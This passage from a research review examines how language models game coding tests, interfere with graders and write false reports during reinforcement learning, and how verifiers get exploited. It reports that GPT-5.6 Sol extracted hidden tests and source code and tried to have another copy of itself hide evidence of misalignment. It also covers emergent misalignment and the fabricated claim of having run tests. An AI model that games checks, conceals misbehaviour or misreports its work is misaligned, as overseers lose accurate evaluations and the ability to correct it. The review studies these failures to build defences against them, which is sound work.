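In a separate, exploratory experiment, Zhang gave AI judges correct programs and false positives with confirmed mistakes. The judges could read the code but not run it. GPT-5.6 separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.96, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 0.89. Code length alone gave an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67. GPT-5.6 had previously reviewed some of the project's files, so DeepSeek's result is less likely to be contaminated.

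The judges did much worse on false positives they had written themselves. AUROC was 0.62 for DeepSeek and 0.64 for another model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, not far above chance. When each judged the other's programs, scores stayed between 0.59 and 0.64, so the judges may have struggled because stronger models' mistakes are harder to find, rather than because the programs were their own. A strong judge can therefore help find a small model's errors, but these results give little support for relying on reading the code alone when the policy is as capable as the judge.

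### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also require something the task description never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the audited problems.

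In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One problem asked that a diagram-drawing tool use the type information in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features the description didn't mention. One description reported a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests checked fixes for three. The remaining 5.1 percent had other flaws.

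OpenAI presents 59.4 percent as the share of audited problems whose tests reject correct solutions. The breakdown clearly supports that description for the 54.3 percent with overly specific or overly broad tests. The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that its model often failed. If all the unaudited problems were sound, about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems would be flawed.

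A model can pass some of these tests by remembering the published fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that was not in the description, and in its written reasoning the model referred to the software version that had introduced that parameter. Using such a test as a training reward would favor remembering the original fix over writing a different one that works.

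OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4 percent of the public tasks), and software engineers classified 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

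Some of these tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 percent of all the public tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. The best models had already passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix.

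SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro measure finished models, but developers build training environments such as SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym similarly, by pairing problems from software projects with tests. If those tests were like the one for `get_annotation`, training would favor solutions that happen to use the required name over equally good ones that don't.

### Fitting the tests and interfering with grading

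The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts. A policy can also deliberately try to get a passing result without solving the task, in two broad ways. It can *fit the tests* by writing a program that handles the tested cases but not the task, as the list of leap years does. Or it can *interfere with grading* by changing the tests, the grader or the environment so that a failing program appears to pass.

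Hidden and randomized tests make it harder for a model to write code that only fits the tests, but they don't stop the code from interfering with the grader. To prevent that, developers need to keep the grader where the code can't reach it. According to Gupta and Joshi, a study of 13 frontier models using software tools found exploits in 0 to 22.3 percent of attempts, depending on the model. Hardening the graders reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing the share of tasks completed.

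The evaluation organization METR encountered both kinds of exploit in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. The model obtained information about hidden tests in one case and extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer in another.

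| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, but they show how much an execution-based score can depend on detecting cheating. A grader that detected none would produce the figures in the last row. METR found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

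METR tested a finished model, so the results don't show what caused the cheating. But if the same cheating went undetected during training, the reward would reinforce it.

### Detecting exploits by comparison

Developers could filter such attempts out of training by having a language model read the record of each coding session. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark for measuring how well this works. It contains 517 records averaging about 26 turns, and 268 of them include an exploit. The exploits fall into 54 types, from changing tests to adding superficial comments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records from instructions that asked for subtle, realistic behavior. Three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81 percent.

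Deshpande and colleagues had each detector judge a record alone or as part of a group of five or ten. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent on single records and 63 percent on groups. Comparison probably helps because unusual behavior stands out against ordinary sessions. The detectors were also better at identifying types of exploit when more of the group was harmless.

The paper's "detection rate" is a macro-F1 score, not the share of exploits caught. On single records, flipping a coin would score about 50, while a detector with no false positives that caught only one exploit in eight would score about 45. Claude Opus 4.5 performed much like that detector, with no false positives and very low recall. Its score rose by 34 points when it reviewed records in groups of ten.

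Once the models had detected an exploit, they usually identified direct manipulation of tests correctly, scoring between 60 and 95 percent. They scored at most 40 percent on types of exploit that depend on understanding the purpose of the task, such as leaking information or misusing a tool. They also relied too much on the people and agents in the records, and often found nothing wrong if the user had accepted a solution or the coding agent had openly described its shortcut.

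Group comparison suits GRPO, which already generates several responses to each prompt. But Deshpande and colleagues did not use a detector in training, and their exploits all came from one model instructed to produce them. The detectors also date from January 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Effects outside the coding tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that a model that learns reward hacking, such as exploiting a coding reward, can become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because harmful behavior appears in situations that the training did not cover.

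*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicates the effect in a simple open-source training environment. The researchers ran reinforcement learning four or five times in each of several settings and tested the final models for misaligned behavior. Reward hacking increased misalignment when they did nothing to prevent it.

Two measures reduced it. One was training in robust environments, which removes the opportunity to earn reward by hacking. The other was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model to use the unwanted behavior. The usual explanation is that exploiting a test on request doesn't teach the model to break rules in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that inoculation prompting helped.

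A third measure failed. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents intended to change what it associated with reward hacking. Its answers suggested that it had adopted the new belief, but reward hacking still increased misalignment afterward. The same technique influenced later learning when it was used to teach a new association rather than replace an existing one.

Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the tests, so the code can still be wrong. It may also leave a model that seems well behaved in ordinary evaluations but misbehaves in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment in this way. Removing the loophole avoids rewarding the exploit, so it is the safer option where developers can find the loophole.

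These findings don't mean that every faulty test makes a model misaligned. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment involved no deliberate cheating, and Zhang suggests that this distinction matters for the effect.

### False reports about the work

A coding response usually contains text as well as code. Suppose two responses contain the same correct leap-year function. One adds, "I haven't run this." The other adds, "I tested this on 200 years, and every result was correct", although the policy ran no tests. The second response contains fabricated evidence, but an execution-based reward gives both responses 1, so it does not favor the honest report. If a preference model also scores the text and gives confident answers higher scores, training will favor the false report.

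The same gap affects any statement that the tests don't check, such as how fast a program runs, which files the policy changed or why an earlier attempt failed. Even on the narrower question of program correctness, the models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained learned to bluff when training rewarded unprovable answers.

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehavior as well as cheating. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR gives no rate for false claims about tests, so its post doesn't show how often ordinary coding reports are untrue.

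Developers can check many of these claims against the sandbox's log, much as Su and colleagues checked references against the log of a model's searches. If a response reports a test run, the verifier can look for the command, the result and the version of the program that was tested. Checking the version matters because a policy may pass its tests, change the program and then report the earlier result. The verifier could lower the reward if the run is missing or doesn't match the report, but not if the policy admits it ran no tests.

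This works only for actions that leave a record, and only if the policy can't alter the log. For other claims, developers need a judge, and the detectors in TRACE often relied too heavily on the agent's own account. Penalizing only the false reports that a judge catches could also teach a policy to write more convincing ones. METR raises a similar concern about training against a model's written reasoning, which can push the model to conceal its intentions, and credits OpenAI with avoiding such training. METR adds that it could become more worried if visible misbehavior fell sharply in future models, because they might have learned to evade detection.

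## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect checker

Every check described so far passes some content it should fail. Developers usually measure how often this happens by running the checker on a fixed set of responses. But a policy trained on the checker's verdicts writes more of whatever passes, including the kinds of false claims the checker misses. The checker's accuracy on ordinary responses therefore tends to overstate its value as a reward.

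### How a good checker gets worse during training

Suppose 80 percent of a policy's claims are true. The checker passes 90 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, so it is right about 88 percent of claims. Out of 1,000 claims, 720 true ones and 40 false ones pass, so 40/760, or 5.3 percent, of the rewarded claims are false.

Suppose training leaves the share of true claims unchanged but shifts the false ones to a kind that passes the checker 60 percent of the time. These false claims might fit the checker's biases, such as a wrong nationality that matches a person's name.

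| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 80% | 80% |
| False claims that pass | 20% | 60% |
| All claims that pass (the reward) | 76% | 84% |
| False claims among those that pass | 5.3% | 14.3% |

The reward rises by 8 points although the policy is no more truthful, so a developer who watched only the reward would wrongly conclude that the policy had improved. If one kind of false claim passes the checker three times as often as another, responses containing the first kind get higher advantages on average and become more probable, even if the policy can't distinguish false claims from true ones.

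True claims still pass more often than false ones in this example, so training also favors true claims. That effect weakens as the gap between their pass rates narrows from 70 percentage points to 30.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar decline outside reinforcement learning. A verifier that had no reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong answers at first, but only 17 percent when a stronger model wrote them.

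### Random errors and errors the policy can trigger

A checker makes a false positive when it passes a wrong claim and a *false negative* when it rejects a right one. Let ρ⁺ be the share of false claims that it passes and ρ⁻ the share of true claims that it rejects. A true claim then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a false one earns ρ⁺. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the difference between them guides training:

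J = 1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺

In the example, J falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Gupta and Joshi review one theoretical analysis, which predicts that learning slows in proportion to J, stops when J is 0 and goes in the wrong direction when J is negative. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exact speed.

This analysis assumes that errors are *random*, meaning they depend only on whether the claim is true. A search service that drops one query in ten at random would cause such errors, and the policy can't learn when the service will fail. A *systematic* error depends on something else in the response. For example, if a checker passes any claim that contains an exact figure, the policy can learn to add exact figures.

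Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the training questions. Qwen2.5 7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, compared with 75.9 percent when every reward was correct. In another experiment, reversing the rewards for up to 15 percent of whole groups lowered the score by less than 2 points.

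Random errors can do more harm than this. Reversing the rewards for 10 percent of individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of questions were wrong. The reassuring results also come mostly from mathematics and from Qwen models; 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, possibly because it had seen the problems before. A gain on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the reward is good.

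In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic checker errors on arithmetic tasks. When the checker passed any answer containing the trigger word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. When it instead passed any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gained too little over an honest attempt. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the untrained policy already produced it, neither of which can be determined from the checker's overall error rate.

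Some factuality rewards contain triggers of this kind. Amatya and colleagues reran FAITH, a training method whose reward model accepts any answer that appears inside the reference answer. The trained model gave one-word responses to prompts that call for long answers. FAITH also fine-tunes the model on short answers before applying the reward, so the reward is probably not the only cause.

Evidence is mixed on whether random false positives or random false negatives do more harm. In one coding experiment with J at 0.3, a policy scored 20.8 with correct rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. But a study of grade-school mathematics found false negatives more damaging. The difference is clearer for systematic errors, because a policy can learn what triggers a false positive and do it more often, while systematic false negatives mainly teach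 it to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejects. For example, when a checker rejected answers in English, the policy began answering in Chinese. A claim checker that rejects true but obscure facts would similarly teach a policy to omit them.

Even a systematic false positive may do little harm if the policy doesn't exploit it, as with the incomplete test suites in Zhang's coding experiment.

### A weak and a strong verifier on the same rubrics

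In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how false positives accumulate during training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a verifier judged the answer to meet. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o mini as the verifier and another with the more accurate gpt-oss-120b.

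A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers but never supplied a reward. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The table compares this share with the verifier's errors on the untrained model's answers, measured against the panel's majority vote.

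| Training verifier and field | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, science | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, a verifier wrongly credited about 10% of criteria. About 40% of the new rewards it gave were wrong at first, and more than 60% were wrong later. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points.

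The two columns aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of all criteria, while new credits are mostly borderline cases. New credits also include criteria on which the verifier's verdict changes from one checkpoint to the next. Some of the rise may occur because the policy runs out of real improvements to make, which leaves errors as a larger share of new credits.

An outside test suggests that the weak verifier also did harm. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended.

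Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In about a third of them, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't include the required statement. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have caused more of the kinds of errors the verifier already made, rather than exploiting it in a new way.

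The strong verifier did not guarantee better answers either. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent when it judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9 percent was for being correct or leaving something out. The trained policies wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

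These results come from one training run per set-up, and the panel's judgments are not ground truth. However, the panel members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

### Training against verifiers with known defects

A panel can share a verifier's blind spots, so *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. The policy explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request by naming the features that determined the decision, such as the user's role and the tool requested. Each request has ten features, and there are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out which features mattered. The true reward combines precision and recall, so it falls if the policy omits a relevant feature or names an irrelevant one.

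Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of verifier, each with one defect, and trained a 4B policy against each for 150 steps. The policy's true score was 0.731 before training. The table gives its true score on new rules after training, with two values where there were two runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Sufficiency: checks only whether the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |
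| Recall only: doesn't penalize irrelevant features | 0.69 |
| Outcome only: checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
| Noise: misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Noise: 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Noise: 30% of the time | 0.64 |
| Coarse categories: can't tell similar features apart | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Outdated rules: one rule is missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| A language model that reads the explanation | 0.87 |

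The policy exploited the sufficiency and recall verifiers by padding its explanations with extra features. In one explanation, it named eight features when three had determined the decision. On new rules, the sufficiency verifier gave the first of the two policies trained against it a score of 0.94, while the true score was 0.67. Naming more features can't lower the reward from either verifier, much as adding easy true claims raises factual precision.

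The outcome-only verifier harmed training in a different way, by usually giving every response in a group the same reward. Almost every response stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy nothing to learn from.

Training with random noise left the policy below its starting score. A 15 percent error rate on each of ten features means about 80 percent of explanations contain at least one misreading (1 − 0.85¹⁰). When Arunkumar and colleagues removed the limit on the size of each update, the same noise drove the score down to 0.08.

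Ranking explanations correctly mattered more than scoring them accurately. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations with known faults and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. The sufficiency verifier did so 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 5 percent for the coarse categories and 4 percent for the outdated rules used in training. The language-model judge overrated the starting policy's explanations, scoring them at 0.88 instead of 0.73, so the researchers expected the policy to exploit it. But the judge preferred the worse explanation only 9 percent of the time, and the policy did about as well as with the exact reward. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them.

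The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten further runs with different software, models and settings, but by 0.02 to 0.10 rather than the original 0.22. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference and found support for none of them. They claim only that overrating does more damage than underrating, not that the numbers apply elsewhere. Their experiments cover one kind of explanation task, policies of about 4 billion parameters and one training method, and they tested several verifiers in only one run each.

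No program can list every fact about a person, so a developer can't calculate a biography's true score this way. But the developer can put known errors into some biographies, as Jiang and colleagues did to test CORE, and count how often a checker prefers the damaged version. The experiments with access rules suggest this count would be more informative than the checker's average accuracy.

### Stronger verifiers

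Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Most of these studies concern mathematics, code or logic, so there is even less evidence about factuality rewards.

A more accurate verifier usually helps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o mini with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. In a coding experiment, the best reward was 0.70 with a 4B verifier and 0.87 with a 30B one. But better accuracy on a fixed test may help little in training. One math verifier was far more accurate than the rule-based checker it replaced, yet raised the policy's score by only 0.8 points.

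Yue and Vance ran the closest test for factuality rewards and found that showing the judge the correct answer improved the result on short questions. For long answers, Zheng and colleagues report that untrained verifiers are strongly biased toward marking claims as supported, which can reward fabrication. This bias is part of the reason for training a model specifically to check facts.

### Training the fact-checker

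He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models of 3 billion parameters to check claims and identify the evidence for their verdicts. The model can search a collection of documents up to three times. It then answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and lists the passages it relied on. The reward is

R = 2w · (verdict correct) + overlap + format

The verdict term is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The overlap term is the number of correct passages the model lists divided by the number of passages in its list and the reference list combined. The format term is 1 for a valid answer. The weight w is 1 if the model lists all the known evidence, 0.5 if it lists more than half, and 0 otherwise. When the correct verdict is that the evidence is insufficient, w is always 1.

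Suppose two passages refute a claim. A model that answers "refute" but lists one of them and one irrelevant passage gets 0 + 0.33 + 1, or 1.33. If it lists both and the irrelevant one, it gets 2 + 0.67 + 1, or 3.67. A lucky guess therefore earns much less than a verdict with all the right evidence. When the Qwen model was trained to check facts without the weight w, it seemed to take shortcuts, and the share of its answers that covered all the evidence dropped sharply after about 60 steps.

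On FEVER, a set of short claims based on Wikipedia that was not used in training, the Qwen model got both the verdict and the evidence right for 49.1 percent of claims, up from 19.0 percent. The share of correct verdicts rose less, from 62.8 to 69.6 percent. False claims remained hard on some other test sets. For scientific claims that the evidence contradicted, the model got both the verdict and the evidence right only 14.8 percent of the time, up from 2.5 percent.

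In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to check claims on the open web. At each step, the model can search, open a page, or stop and give a verdict. Its reward depends mainly on the verdict, but beyond three searches and page visits, it also gets a small bonus for using fewer. It averaged 70.4 percent accuracy across six benchmarks, compared with 57.7 percent before reinforcement learning and 65.0 percent for GPT-5.4 with its own web search.

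Almost all of the checker's advantage over GPT-5.4 comes from the three benchmarks that supplied its training data, where it averaged 84.1 percent against 73.8. On the other three, it averaged 56.7 percent against 56.1. If it were used as a reward, it would also often have to judge kinds of claims it wasn't trained on. It would be slow as well, because it makes about nine searches and page visits per claim, or about 180 for a response with twenty claims. EAVer averages three searches for a whole response.

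He et al. and Wang et al. tested their checkers on fixed sets of claims, not as rewards for another model, so their results don't show what a policy would learn to do to get past the checkers.

### Testing with a verifier that training never used

A separate verifier can show whether a policy has learned to satisfy only the checker it was trained against. For example, the gains from ASC, the sentence-level factuality reward in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, held up under checkers that were not used in training.

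*Features as Rewards* trained a model with a reward from a probe of the model's activations. After training, hallucinations fell by 10 percent, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Responses still contained about 63 claims each, so the drop did not come from making fewer claims. The test is less independent if Gemini also helped label the probe's training data.

A second support checker would also pass copied sentences, even if it used a different model, because it measures the same thing. Testing on new tasks can also hide a problem. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding policy on real access rules, it got the highest overall score of any model, because naming almost every feature lowers the score only slightly when few features are available.

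A policy may learn to fool a verifier it has never trained against. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges also fooled the separate judge meant to measure their true quality. The policies won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative writing test.

Amatya and colleagues found that changing the judge, the source of evidence or K in F1@K altered a model's factuality score more than any of the five training methods did. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the checker's false positives and false negatives separately, on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

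### Early stopping

If the true reward peaks before the training reward does, a developer can keep an earlier checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to locate that peak without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were when the prompt omitted the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, but GPT-4o mini's reward was still near its maximum at the end of the run.

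This signal has only been tested on rubrics. Binary RAR's developers used a form of early stopping with a factuality reward, but they watched for a loss of general ability, not for false claims that passed the checker.

### Ensembles

Requiring several checkers to agree helps only if they make different errors. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that after training, a second checker with the same pass rates must also approve each claim. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, 81 percent of true claims and 36 percent of false ones pass both, and the false share of rewarded claims falls from 14.3 to 10 percent. If both checkers make the same errors, the false share stays at 14.3 percent.

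In practice, judges often make the same errors. One study that Gupta and Joshi review found that nine frontier models provided about as much information as two independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the models' votes recovered at most 11 percent of the loss from shared errors. Another study had more success with a method that corrects for shared biases, but neither study tested its ensemble as a training reward. Claim checkers that use the same search engine would also miss the same evidence.

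### Updating the checker during training

A developer can also change the checker as the policy changes. In mathematics, researchers found short texts that a judge wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned the judge on them. The average number of false positives during a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the policy no longer collapsed. But a new search found other texts that the updated judge accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time.

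In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, using a perfectly accurate checker every tenth step prevented a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

*RLAC* (2025) applies a similar idea to factual biographies. A critic trained alongside the policy proposes claims that are likely to be wrong, and FActScore checks only those, which reduces the number of claims to verify and focuses the check on the policy's current mistakes. The critic's early suggestions were often minor or mistaken, but it got better at finding the policy's errors after several rounds. The critic's suggestions are still judged by FActScore, so the policy isn't penalized for a false claim that FActScore accepts, even when the critic finds it.
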